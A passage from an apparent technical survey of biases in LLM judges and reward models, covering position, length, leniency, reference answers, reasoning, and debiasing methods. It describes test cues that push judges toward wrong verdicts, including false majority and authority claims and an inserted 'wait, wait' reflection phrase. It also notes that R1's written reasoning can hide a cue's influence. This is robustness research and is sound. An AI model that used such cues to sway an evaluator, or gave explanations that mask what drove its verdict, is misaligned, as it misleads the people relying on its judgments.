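Using reasoning, a scoring rubric and judging each pair in both orders together was the most effective strategy for matching human verdicts on MT-Bench. It raised agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Claude's Markdown score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, so its style bias did not fall as agreement improved. Judging in both orders with the plain prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73.4% to 62.3%, because conflicting verdicts counted as ties and every LLMBar pair has a winner.

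*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) proposes correcting a scalar reward model for biases related to features that a program can count, such as characters, exclamation marks and bold text. The correction is made when the model is used and requires no retraining.

### Does the training help with other biases?

Zhou and colleagues trained and tested their judges on the same biases, so their main results don't show whether the benefit transfers to other biases. Their comparison with OffsetBias gives some evidence, because Park and colleagues built those pairs around errors and did not target most of the twelve biases. With the hinge loss, training on the OffsetBias pairs lowered the Qwen scalar model's BSR from 33.3% to 29.6%, while training on pairs made for the tested biases lowered it to 14.4%. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the gap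 suggests that little of the benefit transfers.

Better general training data may reduce a wider range of biases. Skywork trained its second-generation reward model on a larger, more carefully filtered dataset than it used for an earlier version with the same Llama base. BSR fell from 46.8% to 20.4% for formatting and from 21.6% to 6.3% for confident tone, but stayed at about 14% for agreement with the user.

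Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that this newer generation of reward models is also biased against expressions of uncertainty. All five models they tested, three of them from Skywork's second generation, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

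### Can training overshoot?

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs introduce an opposite bias and recommend using them only alongside other data. Strong models wrote all of the wrong answers in these pairs, so a judge could also learn to reject the style of those models.

Training may have overcorrected some of the judges tested by Zhou and colleagues. An unbiased judge should score about the same on the original and altered pairs, but the verdict-writing judge and both contrastively trained scalar models scored 5 to 6.5 points higher on the altered ones. The tests of superficial features, like the padding test in CALM, add the feature only to the worse answer, so a judge that had learned to penalize bold headings or a confident tone would score well.

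The filter may also have made the altered pairs easier, since it kept only rewritten pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged correctly. But all 18 existing judges in the study did worse on the altered pairs, so an easier test is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests for length bias by pairing long correct answers with short wrong ones and short correct answers with long wrong ones.

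Fein and colleagues ran a similar test on school mathematics problems. They compared wrong answers of about 184 words with correct ones of about 171, and then with correct ones expanded to about 477. An older reward model favoured the expanded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was expanded. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the expanded answers, so some may have been less clear as well as longer, but they were still correct.

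Fein and colleagues reduced the error in both directions without retraining. They took the list of numbers from which a reward model computes its score, averaged it over long correct answers and over short correct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that represents length. They then removed that direction from the list h for each new answer:

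h_new = h − (p · h) p

If length affected only the first number in the list, the correction would set that number to zero. The correction narrowed the gap between long and short correct answers without lowering accuracy on the short ones. It also reduced the penalty for uncertainty, but it did not work well on preferences for agreement with the user or for a particular model's writing style, which a single direction does not capture.

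## Can these judges tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one?

Judges can often tell the difference if they can solve the problem themselves or if the prompt includes the right answer. Training a judge on correct and incorrect answers helps, especially in mathematics, but trained judges still make many errors on hard questions. On 19% of *JudgeBench* pairs, the 70-billion-parameter J1 picks the wrong answer regardless of which answer is shown first.

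Correctness bias is harder to train away than position, length or style bias because the judge has to work out which answer is right, as well as ignore misleading cues. Suppose a judge compares two answers to 17 × 24, 408 and 388, that show the same amount of working in the same layout. If it can't do the multiplication, it will have to guess even if it has none of the other biases, and training it against style bias, for example with pairs that teach it to distrust bold headings, won't fix this.

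A judge that only guesses makes random errors, but its errors become a bias if it relies on how an answer sounds, because language models' wrong answers often sound right. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Carol, who spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. A proposed solution correctly adds these up to 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and concludes that editing took 12% of her time. The right answer is 20%. A scalar reward model gave this solution 0.84, perhaps because 12% is a plausible percentage. The generative verifier wrote out the division with matching units and gave the solution 0.25.

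### Choosing among several solutions

Zhang and colleagues tested their verifiers with best-of-N selection. A language model drafts N solutions to a problem, the judge scores each one, and only the top-scoring solution counts. Every judge chooses from the same drafts, so any difference in the share of problems solved comes from the judge.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a generative verifier raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among solutions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. The verifier, a fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, chose better than Gemini 1.0 Pro did when prompted to judge, although Gemini was the more capable model and also cast 32 votes on each solution.

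A scalar verifier provides much of the same benefit. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved on four harder or broader mathematics tests. Both verifiers were trained only on grade-school problems.

| Test | Single draft, no judge | Scalar verifier | Generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
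| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The generative verifier's lead grows from 0.5 to 3.5 points as difficulty increases. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, it raised the share solved from 28% to 44.6%. It also matched the scalar verifier's 32-draft result with about five drafts, 6.4 times fewer. But it writes 32 rationales for each draft, or 160 in all, while the scalar verifier writes none, so using fewer drafts doesn't necessarily reduce computation.

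The gain seems to come from the written rationale. A generative verifier that answered "Yes" or "No" without one did as well as the scalar verifier or only slightly better. The quality of the training rationales also matters. Verifiers improved when the model writing those rationales had a reference solution. On two word-puzzle tasks, a program wrote flawless rationales for lists of two to four words, and a verifier trained on them nearly matched a perfect judge on lists of five and six words.

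### Accuracy on hard pairs

Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with other judges on *JudgeBench* and PPE Correctness. The first four judges in the table are based on Llama 70B models. The *JudgeBench* column gives position-consistent accuracy, where guessing would score 25%, and the PPE column gives single-order accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Training beyond a general-purpose model | *JudgeBench* | PPE Correctness |
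|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 48.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama-70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Imitating R1's reasoning | 46.0 | 71.1 |
| EvalPlanner-70B | Judging, with DPO | 56.6 | 70.2 |
| J1-70B | Judging, with GRPO | 60.0 | 72.9 |
| o1-mini | General reasoning | 64.2 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General reasoning | 68.9 | 76.5 |

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs. Training Llama on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in this way did not improve its score on *JudgeBench*. Training it on 22,000 judging pairs raised the score by 8 points with EvalPlanner's method and 11 with J1's, so general reasoning training is evidently no substitute for training on judging.

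The result on PPE Correctness is less clear-cut, because the distilled model gained 5.4 points there, more than EvalPlanner and not far behind J1. The different metrics may explain part of the contrast with *JudgeBench*. By the accuracy identity, a judge that is right in both orders on 46% of pairs could have a single-order accuracy of up to 73%, so the distilled model may recognise correct answers fairly well but change its verdict with the order. *JudgeBench* is also small, and the model's 2.6-point loss there amounts to nine of 350 pairs. Its 14-point deficit against J1 is too large to attribute to the small sample.

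Training to judge does not always help smaller models either. The 8-billion-parameter EvalPlanner scored 30.2% on *JudgeBench*, slightly below the untrained Llama's 32.3%, while J1 reached 42.0%.

J1 improved most in mathematics, the source of all its training pairs that had checkable answers. On the mathematics part of PPE Correctness, the 70B model rose from 73.1% to 86.0%. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 61.2% to 65.9%, and the 8B version reached just 53.2%. Training may have taught the judge to use mathematical knowledge it already had, without giving it the scientific knowledge it lacked.

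Scalar models are better at this task than the results from *Generative Verifiers* suggest. Whitehouse and colleagues list a 27-billion-parameter scalar model from DeepSeek at 66.7% on PPE Correctness and DeepSeek-GRM, a generative model of the same size, at 59.8%. With 32 samples and a filter for unreliable judgments, DeepSeek-GRM still reached only 63.2%.

*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) found a similar gap on *JudgeBench*. Skywork's second-generation 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 76.4%, while the prompted judges Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored about 61%. The Qwen judges had to answer within 64 tokens with their reasoning mode off, which removed the main advantage of a generative judge. Still, the scalar model's score exceeds J1-70B's single-order average of 70.8%, though on a different selection of pairs. A judge can evidently learn to recognise many wrong answers without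 checking them in writing.

*JudgeBench* scores from different sources are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scores 68.9% in the table above but 80.5% on Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, a web page that collects published results without stating the metric. On the same page, the reasoning version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 83.9% and the non-reasoning version 74.0%, so general reasoning training may help more than the distilled Llama's results suggest. Newer models have scored higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4% of the labels in the single-verdict tests by Norman and colleagues.

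Proofs are harder to judge because the judge has to check the whole argument, not just a final answer. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested judges on 200 proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 85.5% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that costs about a hundredth as much to run as Opus, did at least as well at 87.5%. The two frontier models matched finer differences in human scores more closely, so GPT-OSS-120B is a better substitute for filtering proofs than for ranking them.

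### Solving a problem and judging it

A judge that can solve a problem should be able to recognise a wrong answer to it. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, better solvers were indeed better judges on average, but individual models often misjudged questions they had solved. The researchers call this the solve-to-judge gap and define it as

gap = P(wrong verdict | the model solved the question)

The gap for Qwen2.5-7B, the starting model, averaged 37.3%. It was 33.7% on mathematics and 44.5% on GPQA. A judge that guessed at random would have a gap of 50%. GPQA is multiple choice, so the model probably guessed some of its correct answers, and the gap partly reflects questions it did not understand.

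Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well while they are judging. In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Qwen solved this correctly, deriving f(8) = 2 and answering 10. But when it judged two answers to the problem, it approved one that gave (2, 2) and a sum of 4, and criticised the other for deriving (8, 2). GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake in the 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues.

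Their training method, S2J, splits the reward equally between the judge's own solution and its verdict. The table illustrates the effect by comparing the advantages that GRPO's formula would give a group of four judgments, one for each combination of outcomes, under the two kinds of reward. Sun and colleagues used a variant of GRPO.

| Judge's own solution | Verdict | Advantage, verdict reward only | Advantage, S2J reward |
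|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +1.00 | +1.41 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.00 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | +1.00 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1.00 | −1.41 |

In this group, the verdict reward also reinforces the lucky verdict, while S2J reinforces only the judgment that gets both right.

Rewarding both the solution and the verdict worked best, raising accuracy on PPE Correctness from 56.7% to 65.5% and reducing the gap to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict raised accuracy to 62.5%, while rewarding only the solution lowered it to 53.4% and widened the gap to 44.5%.

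A judge with a small gap on checkable questions can still judge other questions poorly. When the training data contained only mathematics, the gap fell to 20.9%, but agreement with people's choices on PPE Preference also fell, from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding knowledge questions and human preference data raised agreement to 64.3% and left the gap almost unchanged.

Judging also involves skills that solving does not. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) asked models to find the first mistake in a worked solution. Some models solved the problem, noticed that the worked solution was wrong and still picked the wrong step. Others failed to solve a problem but assessed its solution correctly. In two such cases the solution contained no errors, so a judge that approves everything would have been right too. *JudgeRLVR* (2026)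 aims to use judging to help solving, by training a model to judge solutions before training it to solve problems.

### Leniency

Leniency is a judge's tendency to mark an answer correct when in doubt. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges*, which is unrelated to Soumik's similarly named paper. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and judges with reference answers in their prompts marked each answer "correct" or "incorrect". The task was easy for people, who agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

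The researchers assume that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c. In the remaining cases it ignores the truth and says "correct" with probability P₊, which measures leniency. It follows that

P(accepts a wrong answer) = (1 − P_c) × P₊

P(rejects a right answer) = (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊)

A judge with P₊ = 0.5 is as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one. Llama-2-70B has a P_c of 0.66 and a P₊ of 0.99, so it accepts 0.34 × 0.99 = 34% of wrong answers and rejects almost no right ones. The last two columns below show both error rates for the other estimates, calculated with the same formulas.

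| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |

All the prompted judges were lenient, while JudgeLM, the only fine-tuned judge in the study, was strict. This is only weak evidence that fine-tuning corrects leniency. JudgeLM was trained to score two answers side by side, so the unfamiliar one-word format may have caused its errors. It was also about as unreliable overall as Llama-2-70B, which erred toward leniency.

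Leniency here refers to error rates, so a lenient judge can still reject more right answers than it accepts wrong ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right, GPT-4's error rates mean it would reject about three right answers and accept about two wrong ones.

The same distinction matters for newer judges. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared judges with experts who had marked legal research item by item. For every wrong item it accepted, GPT-5.4 rejected about 1.3 right ones, while the Claude and Gemini judges rejected 3.2 to 3.3. The experts passed 67.7% of the items, so there were about twice as many right items to reject as wrong ones to accept, which makes all the judges look stricter in these counts than they are. After adjusting for this, P₊ is about 0.62 for GPT-5.4, which is slightly lenient, and 0.39 for the other two, which are strict.

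The prompt also affects leniency. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges of 600 answers to very difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered this share by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. But accuracy averaged 96.5%, so a typical judge made only about 21 errors, and a shift of 28.9 points is about six answers.

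### When a reference answer helps

A reference answer helps most when the question has one right answer that the judge can't reliably work out. With the reference, the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. When Sun and colleagues put the right answer in the prompt, judging accuracy rose to about 95% for all their models, including those that were poor at solving the problems.

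The high accuracy that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found on such difficult questions also depended on reference answers. That accuracy may be somewhat overstated, because the judges helped set the labels they were scored against. If at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on an answer, the majority verdict became the label, so a mistake that nearly all shared would count as correct. Lower reasoning effort did not reduce accuracy, which makes sense if the task is mostly comparing answers with the reference.

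A larger judge may not help much without a reference, meaning a correct result to compare against. *AgentJudgeBench* tests judges on the sequences of software calls that AI agents make to complete a task. On its hard queries, judges of every size levelled off at 77 to 82% accuracy without a reference.

Current models rarely disagree when judging answers to questions with known solutions. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the same set of puzzle answers, and each pair agreed on 95 to 97% of them. For one model that wrote longer replies, agreement between two of the judges fell to 90.9%. The choice among these three judges therefore makes little difference on such questions, but they could still be inaccurate, since judges can share a mistake.

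References are less useful for deciding how complete an answer must be. Thakur and colleagues gave their judges references, and GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of the under-specified ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. Some weaker judges even accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question. Thakur and colleagues suggest that these judges may have graded the reference instead of the answer.

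A judge that relies on comparison with a reference proof could also reject a valid proof that doesn't resemble it. If the reference gives only the final answer, the comparison can't reveal faulty working. A solution with two errors that cancel out will pass as long as it reaches 408.

Developers often have no reference answer for new questions. They can have the judge solve the problem in a separate call and use that solution as the reference, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4. This keeps the answers under review from influencing the solution, but if the solution is wrong, the judge may reject a correct answer because it doesn't match.

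## Does reasoning before scoring make a judge less biased?

Reasoning usually makes a judge less biased on questions with checkable answers, but it helps less on matters of taste. In the cleanest comparison, turning on a small model's reasoning cut the share of verdicts that changed with answer order from 24% to 4% on mathematics and code, but left it at 5% on ordinary chat questions. Reasoning judges still follow misleading cues, such as a claim that most people prefer the wrong answer.

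To isolate the effect of reasoning, a researcher has to vary only the reasoning. J1's lower flip rate can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because training changed the judge's verdicts along with its reasoning. The fairest test uses a model whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing its weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a closely related model that doesn't reason is less exact, since the two also differ in training. Researchers can also ask an ordinary model to explain its judgment before giving a verdict, but a few sentences of explanation may not have the same effect as the long chain of thought of a model trained to reason.

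### One model with reasoning on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the same prompt with thinking mode on and off. Each model judged every RewardBench pair in both orders. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's results in percent. Chat Hard includes the adversarial pairs from LLMBar.

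| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Flips, reasoning off | Flips, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 78.8 | 27.2 | 20.0 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.1 | 96.1 | 23.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning made the judge more accurate as well as more stable, unlike J1's consistency reward. The accuracy identity implies that the share of Chat Hard pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from about 46% to 69%, and the share it got wrong in both fell from 26% to 11%.

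Much of the drop in flips follows from the higher accuracy, since the flip rate can't exceed twice the error rate. On mathematics and code, the flip rate was about half of that maximum with reasoning off and slightly less than half with it on. On Chat Hard, it rose from about a third to nearly half. These are estimates, because the flip rates come from a sample of 1,000 RewardBench pairs. They suggest that reasoning reduces order effects mostly by leaving the judge uncertain about fewer pairs, rather than by making it less sensitive to order when it is uncertain.

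Jayarao and colleagues also added misleading or irrelevant material to the prompts. The next table shows what percentage of the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts changed, averaged over the parts of RewardBench.

| Change to the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| The worse answer is padded (Chat Hard and Reasoning only) | 26.1 | 16.5 |
| The answers swap places | 16.6 | 8.7 |
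| "90% of people" prefer one answer | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| An answer's author belongs to a named demographic group | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| An irrelevant sentence describes an answer's author | 10.8 | 6.2 |
| An answer's author is Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 8.8 | 6.8 |

With reasoning on, the average improves for every cue, but results don't improve in every part of the benchmark. On Chat Hard, naming the author changed 16.3% of verdicts with reasoning on and 14.3% with it off. This exception is small, but it contradicts the paper's statement that reasoning helps for every bias and category.

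Some of these changes are probably noise. Both modes sample their text with some randomness, and Jayarao and colleagues do not subtract the share of verdicts that would change if the same prompt were rerun. With reasoning off, a sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter changed more verdicts than the claim that a human expert had written an answer, which would be surprising if bias caused all the changes. Reasoning may therefore have made the judge's verdicts more consistent between reruns as well as less biased.

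Reasoning raised the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics and code from 51.5% to 70.3%, but only from 44.5% to 46.6% on Chat Hard. Jayarao and colleagues call this worse than guessing. However, the program could not read 7% of the model's Chat Hard verdicts with reasoning on. If those counted as errors, the model was right on half of the rest, the same rate as guessing.

Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt gained 4.5 points and used 8.2 times as much, because the judge had to read the examples every time. Combining several sampled verdicts tripled the computation and gained less than a point, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't come from extra computation alone. Computation here is measured in arithmetic operations, not waiting time.

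### DeepSeek-R1 and majority claims

The results are more mixed for larger models. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family, and Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70B, a version of that Llama model distilled from R1. It also included GPT-4o.

In one test, the prompt falsely claimed that most people favoured the wrong answer. For instance, a judge comparing 408 and 388 as answers to 17 × 24 might read that 90% of people prefer 388. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on four sets of preference pairs.

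| Model | Reasoning model? | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 45 | 36 | 30 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 36 | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 56 | 32 | 30 | 28 |
| R1-70B | Yes | 44 | 35 | 12 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | No | 11 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

When shown majority claims, R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four sets, and R1-70B lost less than Llama on three. These figures from Wang, Lou and colleagues contradict their statement that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to such claims. R1's losses were still large, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, resisted the claims best, so whatever made it resistant mattered more than reasoning did.

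When told that a majority preferred one answer, R1 typically began its written reasoning by assessing both answers, then discussed that claim, and finally introduced new criteria that favoured the majority's supposed choice. The reasoning reads like an independent judgment, so a developer who checked only the explanation could easily miss the claim's influence.

The measurements are noisy, so small differences between models mean little. Each test reports the model's accuracy without any cue, which should be about the same every time. But for V3 on Emerton it is 70% in one table and 54% in another, and for R1-70B on mathematics questions it ranges from 37% to 57%. Under majority claims, R1 has an advantage over V3 on every set, ranging from 6 to 19 points, and this consistency is better evidence than the size of the advantage on any one set.

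An unusually low baseline may also explain most of the rise in GPT-4o's accuracy on Emerton, from 66% to 80%, when the prompt said that an authority supported the wrong answer. In the paper's other tests without any cue, GPT-4o scored 76% to 80% on the same set. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest instead that the reference to an expert may trigger more careful checking.

### Factual questions

Wang, Lou and colleagues also used ten-option multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Here the model answers the questions itself, which is closer to taking an exam than to judging someone else's answer. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the prompt included a claim that an authority supported a wrong option; negative numbers are gains.

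| Model | Mathematics | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27 | 31 | 18 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 20 | 17 | 6 |
| R1-70B | 19 | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | −1 | 2 |

R1 resisted false authority much better than V3 in mathematics and chemistry, where a model can often work out the answer. In history and psychology, where a model more often has to remember a fact, R1 did no better. This fits the explanation that reasoning protects a judge by letting it check the claim. But in one chemistry example, R1 reached the right answer, then switched to the one credited to an expert.

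Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions. This holds for R1, but R1-70B, the model distilled from it, did worse than Llama in three of the four subjects. Training R1-70B to imitate R1's reasoning evidently did not give it R1's resistance to bias, and it had not improved the model's score on *JudgeBench* either.

The results for majority claims on factual questions point the same way but are less reliable. When the prompt included such a claim, R1 kept 82% of its mathematics answers and V3 kept 76%, while R1-70B kept 48% and Llama 64%. For both reasoning models, the paper prints identical figures for history and psychology. This is probably a copying error in the history column, because R1's uncued history accuracy in the other tests is well below the printed 82%.

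Irrelevant text hurt the reasoning models less. On Emerton, adding a sentence such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 30 points for V3 and 12 for R1, and by 20 points for Llama and 4 for R1-70B. (The paper's text gives R1's loss as 18 points, which is the average for all five models.) On factual questions, R1's accuracy changed by no more than 4 points.

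### The last answer and imitated reflection

Wang, Lou and colleagues say that reasoning models favour whichever answer comes last. R1 did so on the preference pairs, but V3 did so much more strongly. On Emerton pairs, R1 was right 60% of the time when the better answer came first and 85% when it came last, compared with 39% and 93% for V3. Averaged over the four sets, putting the better answer last instead of first raised accuracy by about 35 points for V3 and 11 points for R1.

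So the preference is a trait of the DeepSeek models, and reasoning is associated with a weaker preference. In the Llama family, the direction of the preference changed on Emerton. Llama was 25 points more accurate when the better answer came first, while R1-70B was 11 points more accurate when it came last. On Orca, R1-70B slightly favoured the first answer.

Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest an explanation. Training examples for reasoning models usually put a long chain of thought before the final answer, so a model may treat the first answer as a draft and the second as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. They report that the phrase made the DeepSeek models choose the second answer more often, and call the effect superficial reflection bias. Zhou and colleagues later included the same cue in JudgeBiasBench.

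The test supports the idea that text resembling reflection can influence a verdict, but it doesn't show that reasoning training is responsible, because V3 reacted similarly. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models share training data that could explain this. V3 also favoured the beginning of the list on ten-option chemistry questions, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for conclusions. It answered 57% correctly when the right option came first and 37% when it came last. R1 scored 92% and 91% in the same positions.

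### Telling the judge to check itself

A developer can also prompt a judge to look for bias in its own reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues tried a general self-reflection prompt, which told the model to check whether it was biased and adjust if so. They compared it with a prompt that warned about each specific bias and with a set of five worked examples. The table gives the average percentage-point gain in accuracy for all five models when the prompt also contained a misleading cue.

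| Cue and questions | Self-reflection | Specific warnings | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim, Truthy | 10 | 19 | 27 |
| Majority claim, chemistry | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| False authority, Truthy | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| False authority, chemistry | 16 | 14 | 12 |

On Truthy, the majority claim had lowered average accuracy from 64% to 47%. Self-reflection brought it back to 57%, a useful gain for one extra instruction. The researchers picked Truthy as especially prone to bias, but majority claims had lowered accuracy less there than on the other three preference sets, so the result may not carry over to harder cases.

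Self-reflection helped reasoning models only slightly more than other models, though Wang, Lou and colleagues say it works particularly well for them. Across the four tests in the table, the two reasoning models gained an average of about 9 points and the other three about 8. Llama, one of the other three, gained 28 points against false authority in chemistry, more than either reasoning model.

Self-reflection did not reduce position bias. On Truthy, average accuracy fell from 70% to 69% when the better answer came first and rose from 74% to 78% when it came last, so the gap widened.

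The worked examples seem to do best on Truthy, but the judges may have learned a new shortcut from them. In the example for majority claims, the majority prefers a wrong answer, as it always does in the test. A judge could therefore score well by rejecting whatever the majority is said to prefer. With the examples, GPT-4o, Llama, V3 and R1 each scored 11 or 12 points higher than they had with no majority claim. Merely learning to ignore the claim probably wouldn't raise their scores above that baseline. The shortcut could explain the gain, or the examples might have made them better judges in general. A test in which the majority is sometimes right would distinguish the two explanations.

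### What an explanation does to close calls

When an ordinary model explains itself first, its verdict tends to become more definite. This matters if a developer uses the probabilities behind the verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of reading a score. The usual way takes the most probable score. The alternative averages all the possible scores k, weighted by their probabilities:

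mean score = Σ k × p(k)

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, and gives another answer a 7 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1. The answers tie at 7 if we compare their most probable scores, but the second wins by 6.9 to 5.8 if we compare their mean scores.

One study tested GPT-4o, two small general-purpose models and Prometheus 2, a fine-tuned judge, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. With mean scores, leaving out the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B scored single answers with 79.3% accuracy without an explanation and 72.7% with one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 88.0% and 87.4%.

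They argue that the explanation lowers accuracy because it commits the model to one line of reasoning, which removes most of its uncertainty. But small models needed the explanation when they had to choose directly between two answers. Without it, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, and Prometheus 2's fell from 69.7% to 48.8%, which is about chance.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured position bias by how much a judge's preference changes when the two answers are swapped. Let e be the difference between the two preferences for the same answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. They report the average of |e| and the average of e², which gives more weight to large changes. For example, if one preference in ten reverses completely and the rest don't change, both averages are 0.1. If five in ten change by 0.2, the average of |e| is also 0.1, but the average of e² is 0.02.

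With an explanation, GPT-4o rarely changed its preference on RewardBench, but the changes were usually complete reversals. The average shift was almost the same with an explanation (0.086) as without one (0.087), but the average squared shift fell from 0.083 to 0.037 without the explanation. Squared shifts were also smaller without an explanation in every other pairwise setting the researchers tested.

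This is an advantage only for developers who use the probabilities, because the written verdict still flips if a preference moves from 0.55 to 0.45. The average shift on MT-Bench was slightly larger without an explanation (0.132) than with one (0.108).

Intermediate steps reduced position bias when GPT-4o ranked several answers at once. The researchers had it either write the ranking directly or compare the answers in pairs first. On one set, the correlation between an answer's place in the prompt and the judge's preference was 0.118 for direct rankings and 0.086 for pairwise comparisons. However, the direct rankings were more accurate, at 86.1% compared with 80.4%.

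These experiments used older models and short explanations, so they provide little evidence about models trained to reason at length. Prompted reasoning also had mixed effects in Soumik's tests. It gave GPT-4o a length bias, but it was the best single strategy on LLMBar for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, raising GPT-4o's accuracy there by 3 points.

### More effort and the order of the rubric

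If some reasoning helps, more might help further. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested this on a less obvious kind of position bias. A judge scoring an answer from 1 to 5 often sees a list describing each score. The order shouldn't matter, but a judge may favour the description at the top or bottom.

The researchers showed each item with ten orderings of the list of scores, so that every score appeared twice in every position. An unbiased judge would then pick each position 20% of the time. On HANNA, a set of short stories, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position in 26.4% of its verdicts, and Gemma-3-27B picked the last in 29.3%. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant bias on the same stories.

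They measured the imbalance with the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum covers the five positions, and a value above 9.49 is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-OSS has a setting for reasoning effort. For the 20-billion-parameter version, the value on HANNA was 151 at low effort, 43 at medium and 58 at high. Moving from low to medium effort removed much of the bias, but high effort did not reduce it further, and even the lowest value is well above 9.49. Higher effort also did not reliably bring the model's scores closer to human ratings.

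Prompts that asked for more checking did little to reduce position bias. Across six judges and two datasets, step-by-step reasoning reduced the estimated influence of position by an average of 8%, and having the judge reconsider its first score reduced it by 6%. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced it by 1%. Giving the judge two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%.

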